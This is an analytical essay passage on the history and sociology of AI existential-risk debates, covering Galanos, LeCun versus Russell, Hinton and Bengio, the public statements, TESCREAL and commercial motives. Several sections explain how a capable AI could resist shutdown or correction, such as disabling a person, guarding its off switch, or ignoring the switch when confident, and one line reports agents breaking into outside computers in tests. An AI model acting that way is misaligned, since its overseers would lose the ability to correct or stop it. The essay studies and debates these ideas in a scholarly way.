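The exchange turned into mockery in 2018, when the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned in *The Atlantic* that AI might change human thought and values. Etzioni asked on Twitter whether Kissinger would like to hear his thoughts about the Vietnam War. LeCun offered a more serious explanation, saying that careful scientists avoid speculating about the future to protect their reputations, while people used to power fear losing it and so imagine robots that want to take over. If LeCun was right about the scientists,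 the researchers most willing to discuss the distant future in public were unusual, and the caution of the rest left more of that discussion to celebrities.

### Tracing the warnings into policy

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2018), Galanos started from the work of Collins and Evans and asked how people like Hawking and Musk had come to shape the debate. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", people whose undoubted standing in one field carries over to another. Galanos also draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises and fears about a technology attract money, attention and regulation long before anyone knows whether they are justified. The article arranges press statements from 2014 to 2018 chronologically and traces them into government documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

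Galanos found that the warnings had affected policy documents and that AI experts were largely missing from the debates. A few prestigious people repeated and endorsed one another, with Gates and Tegmark publicly supporting Hawking and Musk. By 2016, proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking. Galanos recommended that governments include AI experts in policymaking, and called for research on the connections between the prestigious commentators, on who had set up the new institutes for studying the future and its risks, and on how these institutes affect AI research.

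Galanos (2023) developed these points in the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom had links with four of the institutes. Hawking was commenting on someone else's field, unlike Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had warned in 1950 about machines that his own field was creating. Galanos also suggested that frightening publicity might have helped the technology, citing marketing research in which bad reviews of little-known products could raise sales by making people aware of them. That is a plausible guess, but advances in machine learning were attracting investors in the same years, and Galanos doesn't separate the two effects.

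In 2016 and early 2017, policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Parliament took up the possible dangers of superintelligent AI but gave them much less weight than Hawking or Musk did. In October 2016 a White House report described the intelligence explosion but advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy, because the right policies for the next few years were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The House of Commons science committee thought it too early for general rules on AI and asked for a permanent commission to study its ethical and social effects. A European Parliament draft of May 2016 warned that within a few decades AI could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and even to ensure its survival. The version adopted in February 2017 kept only the possibility that AI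 could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

A chronology can show that an official document followed a speech and quoted it, but not what officials would have written if Hawking had said nothing. AI was in the news for other reasons, especially after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, and officials may cite a famous name to add weight to a concern they already have. Interviews with the people who drafted the documents would be better evidence. Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019, but they mainly talked about their own field and its funding.

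The finding that experts were absent also depends on who counts as an expert. In a later talk Galanos stressed that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge". That rules out contributory expertise but not interactional expertise, which requires no programming. Press cuttings cannot show whether Musk, who employed AI engineers, had acquired interactional expertise. Treating AI developers as the missing experts also assumes that AI development is the relevant field, and Collins and Evans's theory cannot settle whether it is.

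The talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, gives a more complex picture than the 2018 article. Galanos applies the social construction of technology, a theory from the 1980s in which groups interpret the same invention differently until one interpretation wins. He places the groups on a spectrum from "singularitarians", who expect runaway machine intelligence, to "job-displacementarians", who mainly fear job losses. The second group relied heavily on a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had used machine learning to classify the jobs, and Walsh pointed out that their report was itself largely automated.

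Galanos also distinguishes two groups of AI researchers. Those who built AI from hand-written rules remembered the funding cuts of earlier decades, and they often criticised talk of existential risk and dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. Neural-network researchers had long avoided the label "AI" because they feared unrealistic expectations, and took it up again when their methods succeeded. In this account, Hinton's return to the label and his later warnings helped to change both the field and its regulation. Hinton is an insider, so the warnings came from experts as well as outsiders.

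### When crossing fields is a fault

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's "Epistemic Trespassing", published in *Mind* in 2019, provides a useful test of whether experts are trespassing, which means passing judgement in another field without the evidence or skills it requires. His examples include Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who made confident claims about the benefits of large doses of vitamin C. Trespassers are hard to stop because they often lack the skills to see what they have missed.

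Ballantyne accepts that people may sometimes leave their own field, because many questions are hybrids that no single field can answer. Newcomers might defend a judgement by showing that the other field has no relevant evidence that they lack, or that their own skills transfer to the new problem. Otherwise the remedy is to be less confident or to work with people who have the missing knowledge.

By this test, Hawking's article with Russell is one of the better cases, because a cosmologist relied on a specialist's knowledge and the specialist co-signed the article. Neither Hawking's remark to the BBC nor Musk's description of AI as the biggest existential threat had comparable support. But Hawking could have supported either claim with Russell's argument, and then his lack of AI training would not have mattered. In the preprint *Race Against the Machine*, a psychologist honestly admits to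 having to "stray" into AI risk because the issue is so important, but the admission doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

The AI researchers were also speaking outside their expertise when they judged whether machines would escape control or how soon such machines would arrive. Muehlhauser pointed out that AI scientists have a mixed record at predicting progress. He cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which models and trend analyses tended to beat expert opinion, though he conceded that such methods are hard to apply to human-level AI because it depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. LeCun gave no evidence for his psychological claim that powerful people imagine robots in their own image. Ng's skill at training neural networks qualified him to say what they could not yet do, but it qualified him much less to say that later dangers did not need work.

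Specialists may also have a stake. Many of those Galanos interviewed thought hype harmed their research because it led people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, Collins explains that, under the approach he and Evans developed, people become experts by joining a community of specialists, and can still be mistaken. So even if Galanos is correct that Hawking was no expert on AI, Hawking was not necessarily mistaken about it. But his warning would then have added almost nothing to the case for alarm, and the evidence would lie in whatever arguments he was repeating.

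In *29 scientists an AI conspiracy theory*, the anthropologist Singler (2018) attributed Musk's and Hawking's influence to what the sociologist Max Weber called charisma, authority that comes from followers' belief in someone's exceptional qualities. Others have called Singler an "AI expert", though she does not claim to build AI. She did not conclude that outsiders should keep quiet, because the debate would then also lose anthropology, philosophy and sociology.

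Governments have since done much of what Galanos recommended. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair a scientific assessment of advanced AI, announced in November 2023, with an international panel of experts to advise him. Loss of control remained on the agenda because Bengio, a leading specialist, also worries about it.

Hawking died in 2018 but is still often cited in discussions of AI. The chair of the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights cited him when opening a session on the subject. A witness told the same committee that in 2014 it was "probably only Stephen Hawking and a few of us" who were thinking about these issues, but Horvitz's panel had discussed loss of control in 2009.

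## Leading AI researchers divide in public, 2019–2025

AI specialists could answer Hawking and Musk by pointing out that neither did AI research. That answer became much less persuasive when the leaders of the field disagreed with one another. In 2019 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Fortune (2023) reported that by July 2023 Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, saw AI as a potential source of humanity's downfall.

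### Why a harmless goal might lead to resistance

Much of their disagreement concerned the argument, which Muehlhauser had summarised in 2014, that a capable machine has reason to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set this out in a 2008 paper, and Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. By the same reasoning, almost any machine has reason to become more capable, and also to keep its present goal, because a machine with a new goal stops working towards the old one. A capable machine therefore has reason to resist correction as well as shutdown, so people who noticed they had given it the wrong goal might be unable to change it.

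In 2019 Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, set out to prove a version of this mathematically. Suppose, for example, that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it has a reason to stay on in nine cases out of ten. The theorems Turner eventually proved covered machines that perfectly pursue randomly drawn goals. Developers choose goals deliberately and their systems are imperfect, so the theorems do not show how often a real system would behave this way.

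### The coffee robot

In September 2019 *Scientific American* published "Don't Fear the Terminator" by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Bengio and others argued with him and Zador at length.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is 5%, the robot expects 0.95 cups if it leaves the person alone and one cup if it presses the button. A perfect planner would therefore press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. The robot needs no hatred or fear to do this, so Russell thought it irrelevant that nobody would build those emotions into a machine.

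LeCun replied that the argument mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them no safeguards. In Russell's example, a penalty for disabling people worth more than 0.05 cups of coffee would change the robot's choice. Zador added that violence invites retaliation. If pressing the button that disables a person brings a more than 5% chance that other people will stop the robot, the robot does better to leave the person alone.

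Both replies solve the problem of the button, but a designer has to block every harmful route, including those nobody has thought of. A penalty for pressing the button, for example, does not stop the robot from locking the door behind it. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

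They then argued about Facebook, where LeCun worked. Russell said the company had set its software to maximise clicks, which was the wrong objective for a system that reached billions of people. LeCun answered that the company had changed the objective when the bad effects became clear, as governments change laws. He claimed existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that nobody had designed oil companies to endanger the climate, yet they had pursued profit and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop them.

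LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. He thought the disagreement was over the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people could not change. Instrumental convergence predicts this combination, because a capable machine would have reason to stop people from changing its objective. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by fixing problems as they appeared, as LeCun proposed to do with AI, but this method works only if the early failures are survivable.

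Bengio mediated, suggesting that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but Russell would not. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, so a person could share LeCun's optimism and still want much more safety research. Bengio also feared that as machines became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react.

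LeCun's best evidence was the orangutan, which is intelligent but mostly solitary and shows little drive to dominate. From this he concluded that sub-goals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives. The example shows that an intelligent creature need not seek power over others. But orangutans still avoid death and look for food, and Russell's argument depends only on similar behaviour in something much more capable.

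LeCun also observed in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was fair then, but companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and in 2026 some agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests.

### Russell's remedy

Russell agreed that engineers could build safe machines, but thought they would have to abandon the standard method of giving a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine may have a reason not to disable its off switch.

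Suppose the machine estimates that a possible plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 20.

- If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 6 − 8 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and lets the owner stop it, the value is 6, because the owner will block the plan if it is bad.

The machine therefore does best by leaving the decision to its owner, but this incentive weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and letting the owner decide is worth 9.9. If the owner also mistakenly blocks one good plan in twenty, letting the owner decide is worth only 9.4, and the machine does better to ignore the switch. Russell's scheme therefore works best when the machine is unsure of itself and its owner has good judgement. A superintelligent machine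 might be confident and also right that its owner often makes mistakes.

### LeCun against language models

LeCun's confidence also came from his technical view of which machines could become dangerous. He thought language models such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, would never reach human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan.

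One of his arguments is about how errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of error per token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Newer models often correct mistakes in their own working, and if the formula described them, they could not write long programs that run.

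In 2024 he also estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10^15 bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. The raw count exaggerates the gap because much of what a child sees is repetitive, but the comparison may help explain why household robots lag behind chatbots.

LeCun proposed a different design, which he called objective-driven AI. The machine would have an internal model of the world and search for actions that achieve its objective, subject to guardrails that engineers built in. He thought it was premature to regulate superintelligence when no one knew how to build it, and compared this to trying in 1925 to regulate near-supersonic flights across the Atlantic.

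If LeCun is right about language models, dangerous machines are further off. But his own design is closer to Russell's coffee robot than a language model is, because it plans towards an objective. Its safety depends on its guardrails, and Russell argues that nobody knows how to write a complete set. LeCun can reply that engineers will be able to edit a machine's objectives directly, which nobody can do with a person or a company, though this is an advantage only as long as the machine does not block the edits.

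### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton was already pessimistic about AI in 2015, when he told *The New Yorker* that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google, where he had worked for ten years. He said he had resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that Google had acted responsibly.

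He had come to think that digital minds might be a better form of intelligence than biological ones. He estimated that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about one trillion, yet the models knew far more facts than any person. He therefore suspected that their learning method was better than the brain's. Digital systems can also run as thousands of identical copies that learn from different data and combine what they have learned, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through speech and writing.

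Hinton then argued that a machine that sets its own sub-goals would probably discover the advantage of gaining control. He could think of very few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and his main example was a baby controlling its mother.

LeCun answered that knowing many facts is not the same as being intelligent, and that a cat understands the physical world better than any language model. He added that the most intelligent people seldom seek power. Hinton has a good reply, which is that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap he fears between people and machines, and even the cleverest person needs other people's cooperation. But his comparison of connections is weak evidence for such a gap, because a connection in a neural network is much simpler than one in a brain.

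Hinton and LeCun came closer to agreeing on the remedy. In August 2025 Hinton suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that machines would care about people even when the machines were more powerful. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. Both thought designers would have to build in the right drives, but they still disagreed about how hard this would be and how much time remained.

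In the 2019 exchange, Bengio already accepted that machines with the wrong objectives could be dangerous, but he thought that highly capable machines were not imminent and that researchers might well find a solution in time. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he shortened his estimate for human-level AI from several decades or more to between five and twenty years, which left less time to find a solution.

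He also still has a concern he raised in 2019, that safe designs would not stop one reckless or greedy person from releasing a dangerous machine. LeCun expected well-behaved AI systems to police the bad ones, and thought a specialised defensive machine would beat a general one with similar computing power. Bengio worries that attack may be easier than defence. One person could release an engineered virus in a day, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months, even if the defenders have equally good machines.

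Bengio wrote in 2023 that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and that this had probably made him slow to take the arguments seriously. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

ChatGPT was much better evidence about how soon capable machines would arrive than about whether they would escape control. Hinton and Bengio changed their estimates of when such machines would arrive and combined them with an argument about control that was already years old. LeCun rejected both the estimates and the argument, so even a human-level language model would not by itself have proved him wrong about control.

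### The pause letter

The researchers also took sides by signing, or declining to sign, three public statements. The names listed first under each statement suggest whom the organisers wanted the public to notice.

| Statement | First five names | Their professions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari | Two computer scientists, two technology entrepreneurs, a historian |
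| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Two computer scientists, three heads of AI companies |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson | Three computer scientists, two entrepreneurs |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause immediately, for at least six months, any "training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter put its fears as questions, including "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" and others about propaganda and the loss of jobs.

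Signatories therefore endorsed a temporary halt and stricter oversight, but not any prediction about machines replacing people. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 1,125 signatories early on, including Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind. Nobody from OpenAI had signed. Hinton, still at Google, did not sign, and later said a pause in America would not stop work in China.

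For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 signatories to ask why they had signed. They contacted the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. People too busy for an interview could fill in a form, where they explained why they had signed and what they hoped would happen. They also rated statements from 1 to 5, for example that a moratorium was necessary, that it would happen, that AGI was likely within a lifetime, and that accidentally misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use.

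Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but wanted to say publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to alert regulators or to give companies an excuse to slow down.

Struckman and Kupiec reported, without giving an exact count, that "a few" interviewees shared the letter's focus on existential risk, while many were far more concerned with present problems. One of the few, the software specialist James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others worried about misinformation, fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots, the power of a few companies, and the treatment of poorly paid workers who label training data.

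This course paper has not been peer-reviewed, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. Signatories with unusual reasons for signing may have been especially keen to explain them. Still, the interviewees approved how the paper represented them, and their answers are good evidence that signing the pause letter did not imply a fear of extinction.

The division between extinction and other harms is also less sharp than it appears from the totals. Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist in Sweden, warned that people were building systems "beyond the level of complexity that we can understand and control". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared there might be only one chance to get something right. Both were worried about losing control, though neither was describing a machine that turns on its makers. Vardi, who told the students that doomsday was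 not upon us, was among those who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement only one sentence long. It called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war.

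The Center for AI Safety divided the signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk* into AI scientists and other notable figures. More than half of the first fifty are classed as AI scientists, including Russell and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error who had also talked to Struckman and Kupiec. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–2009, signed too. The other notable figures included a congressman, a law professor, climate experts and Bill Gates. Leaders from Meta, the Facebook owner where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

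Anyone who signed accepted that the risk was large enough to deserve serious effort and could be reduced by it. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who expected terrorists to design a virus with AI's help could sign it and still deny that machines would ever escape control. It also contained no call to stop work, so people building the most powerful systems could sign. Twenty of the first fifty signatories worked for companies that developed AI, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the suspicion that the warning was a marketing ploy.

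### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it.

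The next names after the first five were Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, broadcasters allied with Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had signed. Evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one, which would have restricted their own companies.

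The variety of signatories shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses political lines, but most of the names add nothing to the technical case. Prince Harry's signature is evidence about public opinion, which is relevant to the second condition. The opinions of Bengio, Hinton and Russell count for more on the first condition, which depends on scientists. The signature totals are even less informative, since one of the institute's pages gives 71,390 and another 134,015.

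The institute also commissioned a poll of American adults, in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the 5% option, which would include people who had no opinion or wanted only light regulation.

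Signatories endorsed a policy, but they did not have to believe that superintelligence was near or that it would kill anyone. They could sign out of concern for jobs or civil liberties. They also differed about what they had signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the launch announcement, in which Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell regarded it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

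Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the demand could not sensibly be put into practice. He thought enforcing it worldwide would require an organisation with dangerous powers, and he did not see how safety research could proceed under a ban that lasted until the technology was proved safe. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce.

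Child labour was also already visible when people campaigned against it. A regulator enforcing the 2025 statement would have to decide in advance which research might lead to superintelligence, and Russell and LeCun disagree about that. If LeCun is right about language models, a prohibition would not cover them but might cover the kind of machine he wants to build.

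## Social explanations of the alarm, and how well they hold, 2018–2026

Expertise alone cannot explain why Yann LeCun disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about catastrophe, since the three shared a prize for related work. It also cannot explain how far the fear has spread since 2009, when a panel of AI researchers doubted that machines would escape control. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament.

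Scholars have looked for social causes of the alarm. Geraci compared forecasts of the singularity with apocalyptic religion, and Galanos traced the influence of famous non-specialists. More recent work focuses on the ideology and community of the people who raise the alarm, the money at stake, and the stories about machines that their audience already knows.

### An ideology called TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the pursuit of AGI and much of the fear of it to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics, according to *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of their discussion published by Truthdig.

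| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, libertarian form of transhumanism that began in California |
| Singularitarianism | A technological singularity is coming, and people should help it to go well |
| Cosmism (modern) | People will merge with machines and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; the movement formed around Yudkowsky's writings |
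| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to find out how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future is a moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. A research summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, distinguishes two waves of that tradition. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children, while their successors, from the late twentieth century, hoped genetic engineering would let people choose improvements for themselves or their children. Gebru and Torres hold that TESCREAL thinkers inherited the ambition to create superior beings, and that rich believers now fund companies pursuing it. On this account, the promise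 of utopia and the threat of extinction are parts of one story, in which everything depends on AGI. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because they think nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

Some of the links are easy to document. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and both he and Yudkowsky posted to the extropians' email list in the 1990s.

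Ideology has also affected definitions. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach full technological development. By that definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp trace this definition to a combination of transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the most total well-being. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. But Cremer and Kemp add that an unpopular moral view may still be right. They welcome research on human extinction but want researchers to draw on a wider range of values.

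The usual objection to the TESCREAL label is that it groups together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. These people disagree even on the most important question, whether to build the machines at all. Critics have connected both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen with TESCREAL, but Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while Andreessen wants to speed AI up.

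Some social explanations of the alarm treat people with differing views as allies, which leads to mistakes. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* names "existential risk" as part of a campaign to demoralise society. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis on British newspapers, Horváthová (2025) describes Sam Altman as a prominent effective altruist, though he has publicly criticised the movement. She also attributes Tegmark's Future of Life Institute to Bostrom.

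Cremer and Kemp anticipate this objection to their own similar category. They call it an ideal type, a simplified model that real cases match only roughly, and compare it with capitalism, a useful word even though capitalist countries differ. Globaia, in a simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, likewise notes that many people linked to these ideologies do not hold all the views it describes. This is a fair defence of TESCREAL as a description of a shared background. The label helps explain why certain people in California and Oxford discussed superintelligence decades before most AI researchers did. It cannot explain why they then divided over whether to build it, and it explains little about Hinton and Bengio, who came to the subject through machine learning.

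### A community and its habits

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examine how people become AI safety researchers and how they decide what counts as knowledge. They call these researchers an epistemic community, a network of people with shared beliefs, standards of evidence and policy aims. The term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who studied physicists and molecular biologists and used it to mean the working habits by which a field produces knowledge.

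The paper is a descriptive study of how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and of four of their activities: online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

A student worried about the future might ask 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity, for career advice and be told that AI is among the world's most pressing problems. The student might then read arguments on LessWrong, a forum where readers vote on posts, and learn to talk about timelines and p(doom). A prize or grant might pay for a first paper, which colleagues would discuss on the same forum. Cremer and Kemp report that philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions studying existential risk. The community also has its own vocabulary, and most of the researchers Field surveyed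 did not know what "instrumental convergence" meant.

A community that recruits in this way can easily mistake its members' agreement for evidence that they are right. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for AI risk and 50 find it convincing. If those 50 join the field and the rest do something else, nearly everyone in a later survey of the field will be convinced, although 95% of the students who read the argument were not.

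Most research fields recruit people who already find them worthwhile, and they have their own jargon, conferences and prizes. A sociologist could describe climate science in much the same terms. So the important question is whether the people raising the alarm about AI have good ways of finding their own mistakes.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a little evidence from ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person coded the papers, and with only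 ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not apply the same test to ordinary machine-learning papers, so the pilot cannot show that alignment research is worse.

Members of the community sometimes pay for disagreement. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity that backed effective altruist causes, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates about AI in either direction. The fund collapsed two months later with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had financed it. Thorstad's case against the intelligence explosion first appeared as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, a centre of longtermist philosophy. Criticism can therefore come from inside the community, but these examples don't show how often it changes anyone's mind.

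### Advertising and regulation

Many critics suspect that warnings about godlike machines are a form of advertising. A company that says its product might one day overpower humanity implies that the product is extraordinarily capable. Bareis and colleagues write that powerful companies use talk of AGI to raise their value, and that a developer who warns of machines out of control is certain to get attention.

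Investors have been easy to impress before. Horváthová cites a study of the dot-com boom by Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, which found that companies that added ".com" or a similar ending to their names gained about 74% more than the market in the ten days around the announcement. The gains were similar regardless of how much business a company did online. Nobody has done a comparable study of how extinction warnings affect AI companies. Bareis and colleagues' review of academic papers about AI risk cannot show what a warning does to a company's value.

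Some parts of the claim are also more useful commercially than others. Investors have reason to welcome the idea that human-level AI is possible, near and likely to improve quickly, but saying that it will escape control is unlikely to help sell it to a bank.

The alarm might still help large AI companies shape regulation. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control AI. Andrew Ng said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Strict licensing can protect established companies, since a start-up has fewer lawyers and less money for safety tests.

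In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety had helped to draft it. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If large companies had been warning of catastrophe to obtain such rules, they should have welcomed the bill, so the opposition counts against the idea that they wanted strict rules of any kind. It does not rule out lobbying for advantage, because the companies might have preferred a gentler federal law.

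The advertising would also be poorly designed if it were aimed at the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to mobilise people over AI, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. A cynic could answer that talk of extinction suits the companies because it impresses investors without driving voters to protest. But the cynic could have said the same if the message had tested well, so the result doesn't support that answer.

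The explanation is weakest for people who lose money or work by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Several people who resigned from AI companies in 2026 also gave up money or a career to warn the public.

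When a researcher gives up a fortune to warn of danger, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the researcher would be to do the same if there were no danger. Suppose you put the chance of serious danger at 10%, and a company would issue a warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 50% if it were not. A warning should raise your estimate only to about 12%. If a researcher would give up a fortune with a probability of 5% if the danger were real and 1% if it were not, that sacrifice should raise your estimate to about 36%. These figures are invented, and the second result depends heavily on the 1%, because sincere people are often wrong and may make the sacrifice even when there is no danger. If ten researchers resign after reading the same arguments, the tenth resignation adds much less evidence than the first.

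Those raising the alarm also have mixed motives. Kokotajlo became a well-known forecaster after leaving OpenAI. In March 2023, Elon Musk, who had been warning about AI since 2014, both signed the letter calling for a pause and incorporated xAI, a competitor of OpenAI.

### Stories that everyone knows

Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of the future that technology can bring, which institutions adopt and act on. Governments may fund or regulate a technology based on such a picture before anyone knows whether it is accurate.

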